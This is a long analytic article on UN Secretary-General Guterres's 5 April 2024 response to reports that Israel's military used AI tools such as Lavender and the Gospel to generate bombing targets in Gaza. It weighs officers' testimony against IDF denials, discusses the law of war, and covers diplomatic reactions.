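# Guterres's April 2024 response to reports of Israel's Lavender AI targeting in Gaza

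## AI targeting and the UN's position before April 2024

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that Israel's military had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets for bombing. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied it. Two days later, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said he was "deeply troubled" by reports of artificial intelligence helping to identify targets, and that nobody should leave any part of a life-and-death decision to an algorithm.

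Guterres had called since 2018 for a ban on weapons that can select and kill people without human involvement. IDF officers had talked to journalists about their AI, with some pride, since at least 2021, but they had mostly described software that recommends targets to humans.

### What a Secretary-General can do

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and has no power over its member states. He can speak, write reports, bring governments together and, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, put before the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Among the UN's political bodies, only the Council can compel a state to stop fighting, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. On 6 December 2023, Guterres invoked Article 99 for the first time in his tenure and appealed for a ceasefire in Gaza. Two days later, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding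 one.

### The law of attack, and two kinds of system

The law of war applies to targeting software, whatever it is called. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit, and lawyers judge a commander on what he could have known before the attack. The duty to take precautions requires him to do whatever is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but they bind every state as customary law.

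Human Rights Watch notes in a legal and technical guide to Israel's digital tools that the law does not forbid an attack on a lawful target in his own house. But before striking a man at home with his family, the attacker must establish that he is a fighter, weigh the military value of killing him against the likely deaths of the people around him, and check that he is there. Software can help or mislead at each of these steps.

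A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to attack to them. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In July 2021, Irit Idan, then head of research at the Israeli arms maker Rafael, described something close to an autonomous weapon to a Jerusalem Post reporter. Ahronheim's article, *The AI game changer*, recounts Idan's explanation of Windbreaker, which detects a shell flying at a tank and destroys it within seconds, faster than any human brain could. Windbreaker fires at projectiles, not people, so it raises few of the moral concerns about autonomous weapons. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, allows slightly more time, and a person takes part in the decision.

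The IDF's targeting tools in Gaza are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, according to both IEMed (2025), the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's view carries some weight because the group has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons and might have been tempted to apply that term too broadly. Its researchers add that the tools still cause similar problems: analysts often cannot check how a machine-learning program reached its result, and people tend to trust automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. The label "decision support" also applies however hastily the person using the tool decides.

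### Israel's search for more targets

In earlier Gaza wars, the IDF ran short of targets because the air force struck everything on its list within weeks. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a paper by analyst Noah Sylvia for the London defence institute RUSI, traces the remedy to 2019, when Israel announced a targeting directorate. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts were to use drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance to build a "bank" of targets before the next war.

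According to Antebi (2022) in *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?*, the next war, Operation Guardian of the Walls, lasted from 10 to 21 May 2021, and Israel attacked more than 1,500 targets. Ahronheim reports that the IDF called it the first AI war, a phrase The Jerusalem Post used in the headline *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*. A senior officer boasted at the time that a new centre could keep supplying targets for as long as the military needed to fight.

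Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, attributes about 200 of the 1,500 targets, or roughly 13 percent, to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), the IDF's tool for suggesting buildings and other objects to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF in 2021, later recalled a "machine" that generated 100 new targets a day, where the military had once created 50 a year, in an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Kochavi seems to have meant the whole directorate, including its people, which may explain part of the gap between his figure and Brumfiel's. Intelligence sources also told +972 that the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days of that same operation, which seems hard to reconcile with the officer's boast.

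Even the modest figure would mean a large gain in speed. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and its companion systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days.

### The book and the lecture

Also in 2021, Yossi Sariel published a book on Amazon, *The Human-Machine Team*, under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Sariel commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, when the Gaza war began. The Guardian's Davies and McKernan identified him through a private Google account he had left linked to the book, in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*. The exposure had already embarrassed him by the time he resigned in September 2024, after the unit's failure to foresee the Hamas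 attack of 7 October 2023, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024).

Sariel wrote that people are a "bottleneck" because, however many of them an army assigns to the work, they cannot produce enough targets per day in a war. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's April 2024 report for +972, quotes the book at some length. Sariel proposed a "target machine" that would score people on hundreds or thousands of traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People would choose the traits at first, and the machine would later find its own. He expected it to produce tens of thousands of targets, and he wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack. But the bottleneck he described included approving targets as well as finding them, and it is hard to see how an army could approve more targets without spending less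 time on each.

In February 2023 "Col. Yoav", who led Unit 8200's AI centre, described a working system of this kind at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. He said it finds "dangerous people" from a list of people whom the military already considers incriminated. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported his claim that it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. He said that the unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and had upgraded it about 150 times during the operation. He also said that his AI tools had yielded 200 new targets, the same number that Brumfiel gives for the Gospel.

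Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as "positive unlabeled learning" and believes that the tool was Lavender or a similar system. Trainers give the program labeled data on people the military regards as militants and unlabeled data on everyone else. The program finds the characteristics that distinguish the labeled group, then scores the rest of the population by how closely they resemble it. Officers rank the scores and choose a threshold above which a person may become a target. "Col. Yoav" stressed that, in the end, "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

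The unlabeled group is the weak point because it contains no confirmed civilians. The program therefore has no firm examples of innocence to learn from, and its developers have no simple way to count false alarms. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, of whom Israel estimated that some 30,000 belonged to Hamas, so even a small error rate matters a great deal. If a tool wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1 percent of the others, it would produce nearly 23,000 false suspects, about three for every four real members. Careful human review could remove many of them, but it would take up the time that Sariel wanted to save.

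### The Gospel in the 2023 war

The IDF had publicised the Gospel before any journalist exposed it. The system won a military innovation award in 2020, and on 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the IDF posted an account of it online. The IDF wrote that the Gospel helped to "produce targets at a fast pace" while causing minimal harm to people not involved in the fighting. According to Brumfiel, the system makes a recommendation and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on. Approved targets can then go to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive them through a smartphone app called Pillar of Fire.

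At the end of that month, +972 and Local Call published a much more critical account, citing seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The sources said the Gospel's output included automatic recommendations to attack the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, including junior ones. A former officer described a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality, and said a person would look over each target but did not need to spend long on it. Another source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

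The pace of bombing had risen sharply. The IDF counted 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, while +972's figures for the four previous major operations work out to between 100 and 190 a day. But nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets began as Gospel recommendations. The same sources also gave reasons for the increase unrelated to AI: commanders had loosened their limits on civilian deaths and were hitting more buildings of little military value.

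According to +972's sources, each target file recorded how many civilians a strike would probably kill, and a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" authorised every strike expected to kill five or fewer. A fixed allowance is difficult to square with the proportionality rule, which requires weighing each attack on its own merits. The IDF (2024) rejects this description in a statement first published that June, saying its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and do not permit strikes by category.

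In the same statement, the IDF says that the Gospel only suggests physical objects that deserve an analyst's attention, and that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own." The November post also had an analyst making the decision, so the two don't flatly contradict each other, but the earlier post put far more emphasis on producing targets quickly. The IDF's stated aim was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's. Sylvia points out that the military never explained what happens when the two disagree.

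Sylvia doubts the more dramatic accounts for another reason. A program that could weigh many kinds of intelligence, judge their reliability and write a finished target file would be far ahead of anything other armed forces were known to use at the time. He thinks it more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets. He argues that this does not excuse the bombing, because if people created and approved every target, they knew what the strikes would do.

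Accounts also differ on what the Gospel identifies. The IDF and +972 both describe a tool for buildings and other objects, whereas Mimran told Brumfiel that its suggestions could include individual fighters. The difference is small when a house is listed because of the man who lives there.

A flaw in the AI's training data is better documented. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, studied the 2021 operation. It found that the AI had plenty of examples of targets to learn from but lacked examples of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. The institute's vice president, Blaise Misztal, told Brumfiel only that he hoped the IDF had since fixed this.

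### What Guterres had asked for

Guterres's own campaign was against weapons that need no analyst. In November 2018, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. He repeated the demand in March 2019 in a message to the government experts who discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In that message, he referred to machines that take lives "without human involvement". That description does not cover a tool whose suggestions go to an analyst, at least formally.

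The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a single government can hold them up. They had produced no treaty by July 2023, when Guterres's policy brief *New Agenda for Peace* urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The agreement would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The brief separately recommended, without a date, that governments develop norms for military uses of AI in general, and decision support would fall under this recommendation rather than the proposed agreement.

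On 5 October 2023, two days before Hamas attacked Israel, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for the same treaty by the same year. They used the usual definition of autonomous weapons, systems that select targets and apply force without human intervention. They also stated a broader principle, that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions, which could cover a tool like the Gospel if human review of its targets were only a formality.

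Other UN bodies had come a little closer to addressing the kind of software used in Gaza. In an October 2022 resolution, the Human Rights Council stressed the importance of human decision-making in the use of force and, according to Human Rights Watch, warned against relying on unrepresentative data and machine-learning processes. The General Assembly remained focused on autonomous weapons, and in December 2023 it asked Guterres to gather governments' views on them. On 21 March 2024, two weeks before the Lavender report, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI as a whole, which covered only non-military uses.

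## The Lavender report and the Israeli military's denial

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a machine much like the one in Sariel's book, called Lavender, was already in use in Gaza. All six had served in the war and had used AI to produce human targets. Abraham names none of them and refers to several by a single letter. +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian, which ran its own article. UPI (2024) then wrote that The Guardian had confirmed the story, but +972 and The Guardian relied on the same six people. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, wrote that Fortune could not verify the accounts, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that nobody had independently verified them.

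### From a score to a strike

The officers said that in earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the IDF's lawyers would allow it to kill at home with civilians nearby. An officer had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his address and confirm that he was home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the IDF made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target, including junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

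Lavender was meant to identify militants. Its developers trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that officers lowered the threshold for becoming a target on days when they were short of targets, because superiors were shouting for more. The list held 37,000 people at its peak. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to fill with police and civil defence workers, who B. thought posed no real danger to soldiers.

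At first, Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The IDF then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had picked someone. For junior targets, reviewers only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. said he could usually tell quickly from a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

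Officers then entered the names into Where's Daddy?, which tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. Officers attacked homes partly because this was easier, since the surveillance system could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. One recalled adding about 1,200 people in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

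Three of the officers said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive ones. It therefore tended to spare targets who lived in high-rises and to hit smaller buildings, which a single bomb could bring down on everyone inside. Software estimated how many civilians would die by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as five people. The estimate might be badly wrong for one house even if it was about right for the whole district, especially when displaced families were crowding in together. One officer said the IDF had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

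The target might also have left before the strike. In one case, officers believed a man was home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had moved his family elsewhere in between, and two other families with children were inside. The officers said the IDF had dropped its usual check after strikes on junior targets, so they often did not know whether they had killed the target. It is hard to see how anyone could have corrected Lavender's mistakes without that information. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

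UN figures that Abraham cites are consistent with frequent strikes on homes, though they cannot show how the IDF chose the homes. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families.

### What 90 percent accuracy means

If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list belonged there, about 3,700 did not. This is far fewer than the 23,000 false suspects in the earlier hypothetical, because the 90 percent applies to the people Lavender marked, not the whole population. The 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake, since nobody has published how many people on the list the IDF attacked.

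A sample of 300 names has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the full list could contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the other problems here are more serious than sampling error.

The movable threshold is a bigger problem. The program gives lower scores to people it rates as less likely to be militants, so lowering the threshold should make the list less accurate. Suppose the staff had drawn their sample from a list of 20,000 names, and officers later added 17,000 lower-scoring people, of whom only 75 percent were militants. The longer list would contain 6,250 errors rather than 3,700, and its accuracy would fall to 83 percent.

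Israel's estimate of Hamas's size also makes it doubtful that the list was 90 percent accurate at its longest, when it had 37,000 names. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, but Israel thought Hamas had about 30,000 members. Islamic Jihad's fighters might account for the difference, or the checkers may have defined membership broadly. Otherwise, the list must have been less than 90 percent accurate at that point.

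There is some evidence that "militant" was defined loosely. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender complained that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He expected the program to pick out more civilians as a result, because it would learn to treat their patterns of communication as suspicious. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by Lavender as a correct identification.

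Abraham describes the 90 percent figure in two ways. In one passage it measures affiliation with Hamas, and in another he says the remaining 10 percent were people outside Hamas's military wing. These are different because Hamas also governed Gaza, and working for its government does not make someone a fighter. Even a correct identification would satisfy only the rule of distinction, not proportionality.

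The officers knew that Lavender sometimes confused militants with their relatives, with people who shared their name and nickname, and with people who had acquired their old phones. B. said that most errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice would catch a phone that had gone to a wife, but not one that had gone to another man.

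Some officers defended the system anyway. One said there was no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, and that he was willing to accept the errors. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. It is reasonable to worry about a grieving soldier's judgment, but that does little to justify dropping the checks on the system.

### Where the officers disagree

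B., one of the officers, said the collateral damage limit for a junior militant was 15 civilians in the first week, though officers hardly counted people then, and that it later dropped to five before rising again. A., an officer who worked in a target operations room, remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. They may have been describing different weeks or different units. The officers said the IDF several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting senior commanders.

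They also differ on how long the practice lasted, and this is harder to explain. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly because the IDF wanted to keep bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Another officer said the tracking list did not grow to include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks into the war, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing ended about when the IDF approved automatic use of Lavender's lists, and the program would have mattered much less than Abraham's article suggests.

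The officers said that by April 2024 the IDF was no longer marking junior militants in large numbers for attack at home, partly because of American pressure. It had also become harder to link people to houses, since most homes were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled.

### The IDF's answers

The IDF has responded at some length four times: in a statement to +972 that Abraham quotes, in a written reply to The Guardian, in remarks by its spokesman Nadav Shoshani on 7 April, and in a June 2024 explanation last updated on 19 October 2026.

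The IDF does not dispute that Lavender exists. It told The Guardian that the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on "the military operatives of terrorist organizations". Shoshani said that other militaries use similar databases. The IDF's current explanation calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that complements its existing ways of telling militants from civilians.

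In its firmest denial, the IDF told The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The officers described a score for how likely someone is to be a militant, which is a prediction in the ordinary sense, so either they or the IDF must be wrong. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which "Col. Yoav" described a tool of this kind, though he did not name Lavender and may have meant another program.

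The IDF's explanation also rejects the claim that Lavender selects targets "autonomously", but in Abraham's account an officer still approved each name, however briefly. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, wrote in its newsletter that having a human involved is not enough, and that what matters is how that person works with the system in practice. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that after Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary based on later testimony, the IDF again denied letting AI select targets.

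The IDF also denies that Lavender is a list of people cleared for attack. UPI could not see what distinction Shoshani was drawing, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, and a database of suspected members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The IDF says that an analyst may not rely on the database alone, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding, and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. As described, these steps do distinguish the database from a list of approved targets, but the officers complain that for junior militants a name and a male voice were enough to pass the first stage.

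On fixed limits for civilian deaths, the IDF says, as it does about the Gospel, that officers must assess each strike separately. It has since acknowledged some change in its rules. In a response to The New York Times about the first weeks of the war, it said the fighting had required "an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations", but did not admit to a limit of 15 or 20.

The two accounts may conflict less here than they appear to, because a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths could coexist with a rule requiring individual assessment. Armed forces often use such a limit to decide how senior the approving officer must be. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the figure for a low-level commander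 was typically zero. A. likewise said that officers could accept 20 deaths "even without special permission". But A. also said that nobody made the individual assessment, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice.

The report and the IDF's denial hardly contradict each other on unguided bombs. The IDF calls them standard weapons, says that aircraft systems release them precisely, and adds that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. US intelligence estimated that about 45 percent were unguided, according to a CNN report that Abraham cites. Neither claim shows which bombs were dropped on junior militants. Precise release also does little to protect a family when their house is the target.

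The IDF does not say in any of its four statements how long analysts spent on a name, how often they rejected one, or how many people were in the database by mistake. It says that it verifies the data and that its tools reduce errors. It also told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". Nobody outside the military can check these claims without error rates.

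### Design and practice

War crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two sides in *Expedient or Reckless*, posted on the law blog Opinio Juris on 26 April 2024. He thinks the IDF correctly describes what its tools were designed to do and how its procedures are supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did with them after 7 October. In his view, software built to help analysts became a quick way to validate targets. He points out that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second check.

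His idea explains much of the dispute, but not the disagreement over prediction. The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people, which is a question about its design.

Elliott's main evidence for haste is the IDF's own count of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and from this Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Those figures would give each target nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. By Abraham's account, the IDF approved automatic use of Lavender's lists more than a week after those 100 hours, so the early pace is weak evidence of how officers used the lists.

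Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected in the comments that Elliott had confused finding a target with estimating collateral damage, which is a separate step with its own formal method. He wrote that urgent strikes may use a shorter version of that method or none at all, and that not every target needs a lawyer's review because commanders learn to apply the law themselves. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza in those first days, and that few targets other than rocket launchers about to fire could have been urgent enough to justify a shortcut. He added that Israel cites legal review as proof that its strikes are lawful, and that review should have been stricter than usual because Israelis were grieving and angry.

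They also argued about Fire Factory, another Israeli tool, which Mimran and his co-author Gal Dahan had described as combining target development with the analysis of how to strike. Elliott feared that it would break down the separation between the staff who find targets and those who plan attacks. Cox answered that no such separation exists and that civilians are safer when the two groups work together. This disagreement is about how to organise a headquarters and has little bearing on whether anyone checked the names Lavender produced.

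Cox's objection to the unnamed sources is more serious. He called Elliott's case "conjecture, innuendo, and hearsay" and asked readers to imagine a court convicting someone on such evidence. The IDF made a similar complaint about the witnesses in the 2026 film, saying nobody could verify whether they had served at all. Elliott, a former journalist, replied that people with such information have good reason to stay anonymous. He also said that he trusted the outlets' methods and that the IDF's own statements supported many of the facts.

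That support is weaker than he suggests. The IDF agrees that the database exists and that a human takes part, but it has confirmed nothing about the speed or quality of the review. Other details make the officers' accounts more credible. Several officers admit to conduct that could incriminate them, some defend the machine, and they contradict one another in ways that a coordinated story probably would not. Cox's alternative, that the IDF cares deeply about the law and used the technology to obey it better, has even less support, since it rests largely on the IDF's description of its own rules. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be better evidence than either side has offered. If the IDF kept such records, it has not released them.

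## Guterres's statement of 5 April 2024 and the diplomatic reactions

On 4 April, the day after the Lavender report came out, journalists asked Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, about it. He said the UN had "no way of verifying" the press reports, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, but he called them "very clear illustrations" of what Guterres had been worried about. He hoped they would give governments another reason to agree on safeguards. He said the states and companies that control the technology were responsible for finding a way forward that "doesn't endanger the human race".

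Guterres's earlier warnings were mostly about weapons that need no human involvement, so they did not quite fit Lavender, but the next day he used broader language that covered it.

### The press encounter

Guterres spoke to reporters in New York on Friday 5 April, two days before the war reached six months. Earlier that week, Israeli strikes had killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. In the official text, *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza* (2024), he condemns the Hamas attack, calls for the release of the hostages, and describes hunger and blocked aid trucks before he discusses AI. UN Geneva's news story, *Israel must allow ‘quantum leap’ in aid delivery UN chief urges*, mentions aid and military tactics in the headline and covers AI under a sub-heading.

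Guterres devoted four sentences of the statement, about a hundred words, to AI. He said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel's bombing campaign included AI "as a tool in the identification of targets", particularly in crowded residential areas, and that many civilians had died as a result. He said "no part of life and death decisions" that affect entire families should be "delegated to the cold calculation of algorithms". He added that he had warned for years about weaponising AI and reducing the role of human agency, and that AI should benefit the world, not help to wage war "on an industrial level, blurring accountability".

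Guterres named neither Lavender nor +972. Journalists connected his statement to them in articles including The Times of Israel's *UN chief ‘deeply troubled’ by reports Israel using AI* and, later that month, Tirone's (2024) *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*. They were almost certainly right, given the questions to Dujarric the day before. But Guterres did not mention the report's claims about a list of 37,000 people, a 20-second check or a permitted number of civilian deaths, and he did not accuse Israel of using autonomous weapons.

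The IDF did not deny the basic practice that troubled Guterres. In a statement that week, quoted in Reuters' *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*, it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". That is very close to Guterres's description, and the IDF had boasted about the Gospel five months earlier. The disputes were over whether any of these tools scored people, how carefully officers checked the results, and whether the tools had led to more civilian deaths. Guterres addressed only the last question, and he attributed the claim to "reports". The headline of the Palestinian news agency's story, WAFA's *UN Chief deeply troubled by Israeli military's use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drops some of his caution by treating the use of AI as a fact, though the first paragraph keeps the word "reports".

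Guterres demanded independent investigations only after he had turned to the deaths of aid workers. Israel had admitted mistakes in the World Central Kitchen attack and announced some disciplinary measures. Guterres replied that the essential problem was the "military strategy and procedures" that allowed such mistakes to multiply, and that fixing those failures required independent investigations and measurable change on the ground. He did not ask for an examination of the IDF's targeting software, though an investigator looking at how the IDF approves strikes might well have ended up examining it. He also did not ask Israel to stop using the software or to explain how it worked, and he did not mention the treaty he wanted by 2026.

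### What "no part" would rule out

Guterres's treaty proposal would have banned weapons that function without human control or oversight. A commander could meet that standard, at least on paper, by having someone approve each strike. The "no part" wording of his 5 April statement is stricter. By the officers' account, a person still made the final decision to bomb a junior militant's home, but software had supplied nearly all the information behind that decision.

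The strictness of the standard depends on what counts as delegating. An analyst who checks a program's suggestion against the underlying intelligence, and is free to reject it, has arguably delegated nothing, but an officer who only confirms that the target is male has delegated the judgment of whether he is a militant. On this reading, software may inform a decision as long as a person really makes it. Dujarric's call for safeguards on the technology fits this reading, since a total ban would need no safeguards. But Guterres also said he was troubled by AI as a tool, without mentioning careless review, which could mean he thinks software should have no role at all.

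The best argument for a strict standard is that human approval easily becomes a formality. Helen Toner had made a similar point in CSET's newsletter. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, put it more strongly on 30 April in *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation* (2024). She said reports of Israel's "target suggestion systems" showed how a quest for speed, weaker human control and the reduction of people to data points could contribute to devastation for civilians. Noah Sylvia, the RUSI analyst, thinks hurried checks probably come from a mixture of trust in automated output, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Requiring someone to approve each strike addresses none of these causes, and a longer list of targets makes the pressure and fatigue worse.

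The other argument is about accountability. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attack that causes excessive civilian harm is a war crime only if the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Suppose a program estimates that five civilians are in a house, an officer approves the strike, and twenty die. The officer can say he relied on the estimate, and the developers can say their program only advised him. Sylvia writes that any failure to protect civilians "must be blamed solely on human choices". He is surely right that software cannot be guilty, but Guterres's worry about "blurring accountability" is still justified, because a prosecutor has to show which person knew what, and the software makes that harder.

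Sylvia also provides much of the case against a strict standard. Israel collects more material from cameras, radar and phones in Gaza than people could sort by hand. Without software, analysts would have to ignore most of it or work until they were too tired to judge it well. He argues that a reliable program would let them consider more evidence and so make fewer mistakes. Planning software could also show an officer how many civilians each choice of bomb or location would endanger, faster than any person could, and the officer might then cancel the strike. If a program makes a better check of a target feasible, it is hard to see why the law should forbid an army to use it.

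If software detects the phones of two displaced families in a house that officers had believed held one man, and the officers call off the attack, an algorithm has taken part in a life-and-death decision and the families are alive because of it. Changing the literal rule to let software stop strikes but never support them would not work for long, because on another night the same program would report that a house held no families, and officers would bomb it on that basis.

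Sylvia supports the technology on the condition that analysts and commanders understand why a program picked a target and how it arrived at its level of certainty, and that they look for confirmation in other kinds of intelligence. He thinks human involvement is arguably most important in deciding how certain a program must be before anyone acts on its output, since a low threshold could make a bombing campaign "effectively indiscriminate". A ban on delegation would not have stopped officers from lowering Lavender's threshold, because they made that decision themselves.

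The looser reading therefore seems much easier to defend. It allows the uses that might protect civilians but still rules out the 20-second check. It does not excuse the IDF either. Sylvia himself concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, though he adds that nobody can fully judge the claims about Lavender without access to the systems. The weakness of this reading is that an outsider cannot tell from a signature whether the signer made a real decision.

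### Washington, Israel and the Human Rights Council

On 4 April, the day before Guterres's statement, White House national security spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified it. The US government does not seem to have published a conclusion. Also on 4 April, President Biden threatened in a call with Prime Minister Netanyahu to make US support for the offensive depend on concrete steps to protect civilians and aid workers. Reuters does not mention targeting software in its description of the call.

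On 5 April the IDF repeated its denial of +972's claims and did not address Guterres. The Times of Israel printed the denial in the same article as his remarks, so readers could think the IDF was answering him.

On the same day in Geneva, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution, *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024), by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions. Paragraph 28 condemns Israel's use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated parts of Gaza. It also condemns using AI "to aid military decision-making" where this could help bring about international crimes.

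The UN Human Rights Council was not responding to the Lavender report, because the same words appear in its draft dated 26 March, eight days before +972 published the report. The Gospel had been in the news for months by then, and its use may have prompted the clause, though the draft names no system. The vote probably also came before Guterres spoke, since the meeting opened at 9.40 a.m. in Geneva, which was 3.40 a.m. in New York.

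The Council's clause uses a stronger word than Guterres did, "condemns" rather than "troubled". It is also broader than his statement, because it is plainly meant to cover decision support, which his proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would have left out. But it is narrower in that it objects only to AI that may contribute to crimes, so an army could keep a program that helped it obey the law. The clause does not specify how much human review would be enough. Its target is also slightly unclear, because the words "by Israel" belong to the part about explosive weapons, and the part about AI names nobody.

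Nobody mentioned AI in the debate on the resolution, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2024). The text has 47 paragraphs, on everything from settlements to arms sales, so the 28 votes for it should not be counted as 28 governments' considered views on military AI. The United States voted against, complaining that the text failed to condemn Hamas specifically and drew conclusions about the conduct of the war "without sufficient evidence". Germany also voted against, because it did not want the Council to prejudge investigations into Israel's conduct. France abstained, mainly because the text referred to genocide without a court's finding and did not condemn Hamas strongly enough. No delegate tied these objections to the AI clause, though they could apply to it.

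Of the nine European Union members on the Council, Belgium, Finland and Luxembourg voted in favour, Bulgaria and Germany voted against, and France, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania abstained. Although it voted in favour, Luxembourg disowned the paragraph on arms sales to Israel, but no government that supported the resolution rejected the AI clause.

The sponsors had softened the text in other places to win votes. They dropped a condemnation of actions that "may amount to ethnic cleansing" and no longer called the blockade "illegal". The wording on AI did not change, perhaps because the negotiators found it uncontroversial or were preoccupied with arguments about genocide and arms exports.

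Israel and the State of Palestine also spoke but had no vote. Israel's ambassador, Eilon Shahar, said the resolution denied her country the right to defend itself and that the Council had never condemned Hamas. The Palestinian representative, Ibrahim Khraishi, rejected merely requesting an investigation into the World Central Kitchen deaths as a "masquerade". Neither is recorded as mentioning targeting software, although the Lavender report had come out two days earlier. It would have been an obvious point for Khraishi in particular to raise if he had thought it would change any votes.

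### The special rapporteurs

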